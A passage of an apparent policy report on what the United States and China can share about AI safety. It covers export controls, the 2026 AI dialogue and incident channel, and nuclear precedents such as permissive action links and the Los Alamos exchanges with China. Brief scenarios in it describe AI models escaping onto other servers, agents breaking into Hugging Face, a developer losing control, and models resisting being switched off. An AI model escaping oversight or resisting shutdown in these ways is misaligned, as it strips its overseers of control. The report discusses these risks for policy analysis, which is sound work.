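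Even a technique with no direct spillover could increase the danger if it encouraged people to use AI more. RAND compares this to better seatbelts and brakes, which can lead people to drive faster. Suppose a military AI system causes a serious accident once in 1,000 uses, and a shared technique reduces this to once in 2,000. If the rival then uses the system three times as often, accidents rise by half. Sharing reduces accidents only if the risk per use falls by a larger factor than use grows, and nobody knows how much use would grow. RAND acknowledges that the same objection applies to some of the non-technical topics.

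Withholding a safety technique can also be dangerous. If an American laboratory found a reliable way to stop models from copying themselves to other computers, the United States would want Chinese laboratories to use it, because an escaped Chinese model could reach American networks. The United States followed similar reasoning when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of scientists, likewise says that countries and companies should collaborate on certain safety research "even when they believe themselves to be competitors".

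The Singapore document lists risk evaluations among the promising areas for cooperation, although Bucknall and colleagues, whom it cites, had put evaluations among the harder ones. The two positions are compatible if the shared evaluations avoid weapons and other sensitive subjects. Neither document shows that rivals could safely share research that changes how a model behaves, such as RLHF, and RAND's concern about spillover is most convincing for this kind of research.

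It would also be hard to keep cooperation entirely non-technical. Two governments might agree that no company should release a model able to break into a power grid without help. They would then need a shared test for that ability, because if each used its own, the same model could pass in one country and fail in the other. Incident reports also need technical detail, because a government that isn't told how a failure happened knows that it should worry but not what to fix. RAND's topics are a good place to begin, but they would not take two governments very far unless technical work followed. RAND argues that early contact would make that deeper cooperation easier later.

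### What American law allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most American export controls, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines this as a deemed export. Under the definition of "release" in *§ 734.15*, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, having a conversation or letting someone look at a screen can be enough. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents and some other protected people.

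Whether a deemed export needs a licence depends on the technology, the country and the recipient. Much ordinary software can go to China without one, but foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List face extra licence requirements. BIS added the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to the list in January 2025, less than a year after the company had signed an international set of AI safety commitments.

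The most important exemption from export controls for scientists covers fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. It does not exempt unpublished technology supplied for the research, so an American company that lent its private training code to a joint project would still have to follow the export rules. Results can also come under the rules if the partners decide to keep them restricted or proprietary.

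This creates an incentive to publish dangerous findings, because publishing them can be legally simpler than sharing them privately with a foreign colleague. Suppose an American and a Chinese scientist discover a serious weakness in a type of model. They probably need no licence to publish it, but they may need one if they decide it is too dangerous to publish and share it only with each other's laboratories. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, published encryption software is a partial exception, which could affect verification methods that rely on cryptography.

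The law also allows some work on shared protocols. In July 2024 BIS exempted certain technology shared to write a standard for publication, even if a company on the Entity List takes part. BIS thought that losing American influence over international standards was a greater security risk than releasing some "low-level technology" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities*, 2024). An industry group complained that the exemption was too narrow because it covered only lightly controlled items and some cryptography (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Engineers could probably use it to agree on the format of an incident report, but not to exchange the design of an advanced chip.

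### How the American rules changed in 2026

In January 2025 the United States introduced a specific control on the weights of some advanced models, as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025. A new rule formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

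Companies still can't assume they may share their models with anyone they like. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

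The Commerce Department relaxed the order for some partners and employees two weeks later, and Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that it had lifted the controls entirely by 30 June. Lifting them left open whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Under that guidance, a Chinese safety researcher could test an American model over the internet without a licence. After June 2026, a company would be unwise to rely on that guidance alone for a long joint testing programme.

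The November rule also makes a shared computing cluster harder to arrange. It requires a licence for advanced chips going into a data centre that will provide companies based in China with computing power above a set threshold. That threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small by the standards of frontier AI. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using computers in other countries. It also added a licence requirement for most shipments of these chips to Singapore, which might otherwise seem a natural neutral site. Export controls on advanced chips also cover related technology, so work on verification hardware may need a licence if it deals in depth with how the chips operate, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safer areas.

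The two governments have no general agreement that would make up for these obstacles. In December 2024 they renewed their science and technology agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded the development of critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). SecurityWeek lists AI among the excluded technologies. Scientists can still write papers together, but a government-run AI safety project would need its own agreement.

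### What Chinese law restricts

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. The revision requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. A scientist at a state laboratory may struggle to tell in advance whether a description of a failed safety test falls into either category.

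China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later regulations require organisations to pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad. Regulators eased this rule in 2024, so organisations need not treat data as important unless the authorities have told them it is or announced this publicly. China has also restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020, including technology for personalised recommendations, and these controls can apply to technical cooperation as well as sales.

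These laws could stop a project that American law permits. For example, a Chinese company might want to share records of conversations in which its model gave dangerous advice. The records could contain users' personal information, reveal how the company's safeguards work, or describe an incident that officials consider sensitive. A summary would be easier to approve, but the American partner might need the actual conversations to find out why the model gave that advice.

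### Publishing to everyone or sharing with a rival

Publication avoids several of these problems. American export rules mostly don't apply to published research, and neither partner has to admit the other to its offices, where tacit knowledge could leak. Outsiders can look for mistakes and backdoors, so a government doesn't have to rely on its rival's assurances. Third countries benefit too, which matters because an accident could start in any of them. Publication is usually the better choice for protocols, testing methods, and verification research that uses ordinary equipment.

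Publishing works less well for research with a large spillover, because it gives the technique to every competitor without the return that the leader would get from a private exchange. The leader may still publish if others are likely to find the technique soon or if an accident would be very damaging.

Publishing the questions in a dangerous-capability test can ruin the test. Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and a model can then score well without being safe. If the questions concern weapons, publication also makes them available to terrorists. Sharing them privately with a rival would limit the audience, but the rival government may have weapons scientists of its own. For weapons questions, it is often safer to withhold both the questions and the answers and share only the testing method and a broad result.

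New ways around a model's safeguards are the most difficult case. Computer security researchers usually tell the maker of a faulty product first and publish once there is a fix. AI researchers could do the same, warning the affected developers in both countries simultaneously. But one trick may work on many companies' models, so the warning has to reach many people, any of whom could misuse it. There may also be no complete fix. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can at least add a filter or switch the model off. But if it has published the weights, neither step will protect copies that others have already downloaded.

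## What have the United States and China agreed to tell each other about AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. American officials also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release. These are mostly the topics RAND thought safest for rivals to discuss. But neither government had published rules on what it must tell the other, or when.

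### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Woodside, California, that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and the Chinese delegation came from five government bodies and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

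*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, from the American think tank Brookings, describes a mismatch at the meeting between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials, which led the discussion to drift into politics and trade. China's list did include its science and industry ministries, so it could have sent engineers. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, calls the results of the official talks modest. Later in 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed before 2026, as Malay Mail (2026) reported.

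After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews. Expectations for the talks were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

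Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, twelve days after the American accusations of distillation. Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Both men were in charge of economic policy, and the AI discussion was part of wider trade talks, so it could easily have drifted as the Geneva talks did.

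Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own list of results. The American list includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The next exchange is due by November in the American list and in November in the Chinese one.

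In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026). Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". It uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's remarks. Neither report describes a separate session of the AI dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have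 been the only exchange on AI that month.

The two leaders expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires on 10 January were likely to take up much of that meeting. The United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami would probably come from the leaders' own talks.

### A pledge on military AI that only one side has described

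The day after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he called one of the trip's major achievements. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would probably allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

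Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen contain no military pledge, whereas both governments published the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. Xi's remark about human control could include weapons, but it could equally be about civilian models. Perhaps Beijing agreed to the military pledge in private and did not want to publicise it, or perhaps Bessent made a general remark sound like a commitment. Until China confirms the pledge, the United States would find it hard to accuse China of breaking it.

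| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same | Who attends, and what they may share |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Absent from the September list and the Shenzhen reports | Which tests, and in how much detail |
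| Military decisions | Bessent described an agreement on human involvement | Only Xi's general remark about human control | Which decisions, and what a human must do |

### What the agreements leave open

The biggest gap is the threshold for an alert. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger one, or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An officer who receives a warning needs to know whom to notify and whether the other side expects a reply.

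Companies have no role in the published arrangements, although they run most of the models and would usually be the first to notice a problem. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, called private-sector involvement a missing element. A government can't warn its rival about an incident that a company has kept to itself. China's incident-reporting rules might make Beijing better informed than Washington, though Chinese officials could still choose not to pass the reports on.

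The agreements also leave out chip controls. The United States had tightened them again three days before Shenzhen, and experts disagree about how such controls affect safety talks. In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, Triolo argues that blaming China's progress on loopholes and illicit copying will make technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Bessent rejected the idea that competition should affect the military pledge. He may be right about a short promise that requires little of either side. A deeper exchange of test results would be harder to separate from chip controls, because Washington could use the results to judge how well its restrictions were working.

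The US government also wants to keep the dialogue narrow. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi urged safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An incident channel is compatible with both positions because it doesn't limit anyone's research.

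### What a warning gives away

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs acting without step-by-step human direction, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese cloud company instead, the shortest useful warning from Washington would have been that the break-in came from an American company's model and was not a government attack. That warning might have prevented retaliation, but Beijing would also have learned from it that an American model could break into well-defended systems and that its developer had lost control of it.

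A more detailed message would help more, but it would also reveal more. If Washington also sent the internet addresses the agents were using, Chinese engineers could block those addresses and study how the agents worked together. To keep other agents out, the engineers would need to know which software flaw had let the first ones in. American companies' software might have the same flaw, and American spies might be using it. Washington would then have a good reason to wait until American companies had fixed the flaw, but to Beijing the delay would look much like concealment.

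A government might also want to warn its rival about the rival's own model. For example, an American model might escape onto Chinese servers, and China might notice before the developer does. By reporting this, China would reveal to the United States how closely it watches its networks and how quickly it can recognise a particular model.

A rough calculation shows which incidents a cautious government would report. Let q be the chance that the rival notices the incident anyway, M the damage if it then mistakes the incident for an attack, and D the cost of giving away information that the rival would not otherwise have. If a warning fully prevents the mistake, it is worth sending when

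q × M > (1 − q) × D.

With made-up values of 10 for M and 5 for D, the government should warn if q is above one-third. It would report a break-in that the rival has an 80% chance of noticing, because 8 is more than 1. It would stay silent about a failure inside its own laboratory that has a 5% chance of becoming known, because 0.5 is less than 4.75.

Governments would therefore use the channel mostly to report incidents that the other side was likely to discover. Safety researchers might learn more from near misses inside a laboratory, but a government would have little reason to report them. The formula overstates the case for silence because it leaves out what the reporting government gains if its rival fixes a similar fault in its own models. This gain might outweigh everything else if the fault could cause a worldwide disaster.

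After the Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union behaved much as the formula would predict. It publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, after monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. An AI incident may leave no trace as easy to recognise as radioactive dust, which would lower q and make silence more tempting.

Governments could make warnings easier to send by agreeing on their contents in advance. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested designated contacts, a system for categorizing incidents, and emergency procedures. With agreed categories, the first message could give only the category, time and networks at risk, and the sender could decide later how much to explain. This would let an honest government send a warning before it had worked out everything the details might reveal, but it would not stop a government from hiding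 an incident.

### Why hotlines sometimes fail

Washington and Moscow faced a similar problem in 1971, when they signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They made a similar promise about unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems and signs of interference with those systems. They also agreed to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. They would send urgent messages mainly over the direct link they had set up in 1963.

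The agreement did not require either side to explain how its weapons worked or why one had failed. The sender still had to judge whether an incident could lead to war, but the agreement named the kinds of event that mattered, which the United States and China have not done in public for AI. A nuclear explosion is also easier to define than a dangerous AI incident. Officials could argue for days over whether a model that copied itself to another company's server had escaped or had followed a badly written instruction.

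American and Chinese officials have often struggled to reach each other in a crisis. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Beijing said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking. The two militaries already had a direct telephone line, which had been in place for years, so better equipment would not have helped.

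A written AI alert could avoid part of this problem, because the recipient can read it without agreeing to a conversation. It would help less if the sender needed an answer, such as whether Chinese engineers had shut down an escaped model. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If they set up a separate channel, they will need to decide which channel handles an AI incident that affects a military network.

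### Learning about a rival by talking to it

Some American supporters of dialogue value it partly as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at a public event in San Francisco that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. Without the talks, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

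Chu's argument could persuade Americans who think that talks are a favour to China. It could also persuade Chinese officials to say less, since they can read her remarks. A careful government might respond by sending diplomats, who can't reveal technical details they don't know. That could help explain the mismatch in Geneva, though nobody has shown that China chose its delegation for this reason.

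The chance to gather intelligence probably makes a first round of talks more attractive to both sides, since each delegation decides what to say and hopes to learn more than it reveals. Suspicion will probably grow when the discussion turns to testing. If an American evaluator asks how often a Chinese model resists being switched off, the answer could help researchers in both countries design better safeguards, but it could also help American hackers turn that model against its users. A promise of good faith would be of limited use, because the answer would contain the same information whatever the evaluator's motives.

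Chinese experts who favour the talks mostly describe them as self-protection. Sun thinks an alert system would be worthwhile because it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". In the state-run China Daily, an expert named Teng proposed limiting cooperation to areas of shared risk, including AI-enabled cybercrime, crisis communication and model safety testing. "Cooperation is not a concession," he said. CISS, Tsinghua University's security studies centre, warned in an analysis that either government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

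In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue*. The article adds that such experts influence the domestic debate but do not speak for the government. They may also be more favourable to talks than Chinese security officials, who rarely explain their reluctance in public.

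China may want more from the dialogue than safety. It called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). This might not reassure American officials worried about capability spillover. George Chen, a partner at an American consultancy, said China sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their AI competition. He still expected some cooperation on common interests, but expected sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons to be left for later meetings.

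### What unofficial experts can discuss

"Track II" talks are between people who do not officially represent their governments, such as academics and retired officials. Brookings and Tsinghua have run track II talks on AI and national security for seven years, starting well before the Geneva meeting. R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, told Brookings (2026) that the talks take place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

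Experts outside government can discuss hypothetical cases more freely than officials can. If an American official said that a certain kind of cyber incident would not justify retaliation, China might take this as permission. A professor can say the same thing and test the reaction without committing anyone. The experts could go through hypothetical incidents and note where they disagreed about whether to send an alert. The governments could then adopt the parts they liked.

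Unofficial dialogues can also explore bargains that officials might have to reject in public. One on the digital economy in October 2025 covered AI risks alongside tariffs, rare earths and the American Entity List. Its consensus text, published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR 2026), endorsed high-level negotiation over those trade disputes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would have found it much harder to hint that a Chinese company might come off the Entity List in return for safety tests.

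Unofficial experts have no access to secret material, so they have less to leak. But they also know less about the systems that worry their governments most, so their advice on alert thresholds may rest on old or public examples. People with recent experience in government or at a frontier laboratory could give better advice, but they could also reveal more. American export rules and Chinese travel advice restrict them too. Edelman called the state of relations between the two governments a constant obstacle, even for academics.

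## How did nuclear rivals share safety technology?

Nuclear weapons scientists had to decide what to tell a rival about safety long before AI researchers did. If a weapon goes off by accident, or an officer fires one without permission, the other side may mistake it for a deliberate attack. The United States therefore had good reason to help its enemies keep control of their weapons. It helped the Soviet Union and later Russia, but held back from helping China and Pakistan.

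### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, explains that the United States first wanted the locks because it kept nuclear weapons in several allied European countries and was not sure that it controlled them well enough. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. American generals resented the suggestion that their troops were unreliable, and they feared that a lock might jam when they needed the weapon. They accepted the locks when they saw that they could keep locked weapons near the front line without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

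The early locks were mostly electromechanical switches, and the newest contain microprocessors. Too many wrong codes will disable the weapon permanently.

Washington let Moscow know about the locks almost at once. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, described them in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan. A speech was enough to convey the idea that soldiers can hold a weapon without being able to fire it on their own. Soviet engineers could then design locks for their own weapons without knowing what was inside an American one.

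The details of how the locks work stayed secret long after the idea was public. Decades later, Bellovin, a computer security researcher who has never held a clearance, searched libraries and requested government documents, but concluded that he knew nothing definite about them. Several sources contain hints that the locks interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators. Bellovin infers that an enemy who took a lock apart would not learn how to arm the weapon.

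It is less clear how much the Soviet Union gained. According to Bellovin, the United States offered it the technology in 1971, and the Soviets declined because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". Their system divided control among the armed forces, the KGB and a political officer. The earlier hints may still have been useful, since a government could like the idea of a lock without wanting a rival's lock in its own weapons.

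### Ding's theory of what rivals can share

Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, asks why states ever withhold nuclear safety assistance, given that a nuclear accident anywhere threatens everyone. Earlier explanations focus on the motives of the state that would provide it. That state may worry that helping would look like approval of nuclear weapons and encourage other countries to build them. It may also expect the recipient to take more risks once its weapons are safer, and its leaders may lose political support for helping an enemy.

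Ding argues that what a state needs to share also depends on how complex the safety technology is. The recipient's engineers can work out a simple technology from the idea alone, but for a complex one they also need the tacit knowledge of people who have made it work, because a description leaves out too much.

A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if setting off its explosive at any single point won't produce a significant nuclear blast. An American scientist can state that requirement in a sentence, but helping a rival meet it would probably mean discussing how real warheads combine explosives with nuclear material, which both sides want to hide. Ding argues that scientists need a long record of technical cooperation before they can have such a conversation. Without that record, the prudent course is to say nothing. Cooperation builds the trust scientists need to pass on tacit knowledge without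 divulging anything sensitive. It also familiarizes them with each other's work, so they can better judge what the other side already knows and why it is asking.

He tests the theory on four cases, using archives and interviews with senior participants.

| Recipient of American help | Technology | Technical cooperation between the two sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little, but little needed | Shared |
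| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Shared |

The Soviet Union was the most dangerous enemy the United States had in 1962, yet it got American help with nuclear safety that a much less hostile China did not get in the 1990s. So hostility alone can't explain which rivals the United States helped. Russia and China are a closer comparison because both cases involve complex technology and overlap in time, but American scientists had worked far more with the Russians.

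Four cases can't rule out other explanations, though. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) notes that the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only about 45. An American who let something slip would therefore have taught the Russians less than the Chinese, so fear of spreading weapons knowledge would lead to the same result as Ding's theory.

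The hardest case for Ding to explain would be a simple technology that the United States refused to share. None of the four cases is like that, but Hecker describes one that comes close. Harold Agnew, an earlier director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 and returned with a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Energy Department refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. If the Chinese wanted only the idea, officials withheld a simple technology for a legal reason unrelated to tacit knowledge. The refusal fits Ding's theory better if they wanted help building the locks.

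### What Russia opened after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries, its stores of weapons material were poorly secured, and its weapons scientists had too little to do. The United States paid for work on these problems through the Nunn-Lugar programme, and its weapons laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, say this work did much to reduce the dangers.

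Hecker first visited the two main Russian weapons institutes in 1992. The laboratories did basic research together, including experiments that used explosives to generate very strong pulses of electricity. Hecker thinks shared science is always the best place to start, because it builds trust and can lead to work on more sensitive subjects.

In 1994 the US Energy Department began a programme to improve how Russian sites guarded and kept track of their nuclear material. This work requires sharing fewer secrets than work on warheads, because an engineer can help protect a storeroom without knowing how a bomb uses the plutonium inside. But the engineer does need to know where the doors are, how the guards respond to an alarm and roughly how much material the room holds, all of which would also help a thief.

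The two governments signed agreements authorising the work, including a new one in 1999, but these did not settle access to every building. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government, reported that Russia was still keeping the Energy Department out of 104 of the 252 buildings that needed better security. The programme could still be useful without full access, because each building it reached became safer regardless of the others. Partial access would have been a much bigger problem for an inspector checking a treaty, because any of the 104 closed buildings could have hidden a violation.

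### American visitors at China's weapons sites

China's weapons scientists sought out the Americans and in the early years showed them more than they saw in return. Their go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had visited Los Alamos in 1978. He arranged Agnew's trip to the test site at Lop Nur, where Agnew walked through the tunnels and picked up rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. In June 1990 five more Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker says the hosts knew that three of these visitors had links to foreign intelligence analysis.

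Pan writes in a history for *The Foreign Service Journal* that what the visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. When Chinese scientists asked in 1994 to see the American test site in Nevada in return, the Energy Department refused.

The Americans also concluded that China kept its weapons safe mainly through careful handling, and that its warheads were apparently not one-point safe. Knowing about these weaknesses would be useful both to scientists who wanted to help fix them and to war planners.

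Even so, the Chinese could hide a great deal from guests. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. That week the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, as a step towards more advanced warheads. The academy's director was hosting the Americans at the time, but Hecker didn't know about the test.

The academy wanted to work with Los Alamos on basic physics and on making weapons safer, but in July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges only on nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised the exchanges. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The biggest event was a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material, held at a civilian institute in Beijing in June 1998.

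This narrow agenda protected American secrets, but it also caused Los Alamos to lose its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists, so the cooperation that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safety technology never developed. Hecker blames officials' fears of Chinese espionage and of Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. If he is right, political concerns had already limited technical cooperation, and it is hard to tell whether those concerns or the limited cooperation explains why the United States withheld its help.

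### The Cox Report and the Wen Ho Lee case

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had information on seven American nuclear warheads. The most detailed part was about the W-88, a warhead for submarine missiles. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox first investigated whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets, then took up the warhead matter in October 1998.

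The committee finished a classified version of its report in January 1999. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use some of it in its next long-range missiles. According to Brandt and Hecker, it also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence.

On 6 March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos and said that the FBI suspected a Chinese American scientist there. Two days later the government named him as Wen Ho Lee and announced that it had fired him. Nine months later, prosecutors charged Lee with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer. They never charged him with spying, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information,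 and the judge apologised to him when releasing him. The *New York Times* later admitted that it had trusted its government sources too much. Hecker, however, calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

The evidence that China obtained secrets by spying is much stronger than the evidence that the exchanges were to blame. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the affair for the Director of Central Intelligence. According to Hecker, the panel agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, which had probably sped up its work. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

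Scholars at Stanford University were harsher on Cox's committee. They said it had got some important facts wrong, and readers couldn't tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources.

Hecker is defending his own programme, and he ran Los Alamos for most of the years in question. The Stanford critics worked at a centre he later joined. But he is right that the joint workshops can't have been the source of the W-88 information, because the informant came forward before the first one. The visits that began in 1978 could have been the source, though nobody has publicly shown that they were, or that the information came from Los Alamos at all. Hecker accepts that nobody can tell from the public record how much China's weapons programme gained from what it stole.

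Hecker thinks Chinese scientists came mainly to learn how American laboratories recruit people, test computer codes against experiments and tie basic research to weapons. In his words, China was after "the 'how' rather than the 'what'", because knowing how to run a laboratory stays useful after facts about particular weapons go out of date. He means this as a defence against the charge of theft, but it is a better argument against the exchanges than the one the committee made. An American worried about a rival's long-term strength might find this kind of learning more alarming than a stolen drawing, especially as Hecker also says that China rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines and now competes in most of the technologies for maintaining weapons without testing them.

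But that learning didn't depend on the exchanges. Many Chinese students attended American universities, many scientists returned to China after working abroad, and the United States described its approach openly. Most of the rebuilding also came after the exchanges ended. The exchanges may have helped China a little, but it would be hard to argue that they were decisive.

### Why the two sides never started again

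After the Cox Report, American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off the American weapons laboratories. In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. His superior, General Qian Shaojun, required a letter from the Energy Department saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because too many officials believed the Cox Report.

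Qian had personal reasons to insist. Chinese media had spread the report's claims, and many people in China came to believe that its celebrated bomb-makers had copied their work. Hu told Hecker that the affair had hurt both men. Spying allegations usually harm the side that lost the secrets, but these also humiliated the Chinese scientists who had argued for cooperation.

China still had an experienced partner in Russia. The two countries' weapons institutes had been working together since the early 1990s, and Hecker finds that they concentrated on science relevant to weapons rather than on security and safeguards. The United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

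### What survived

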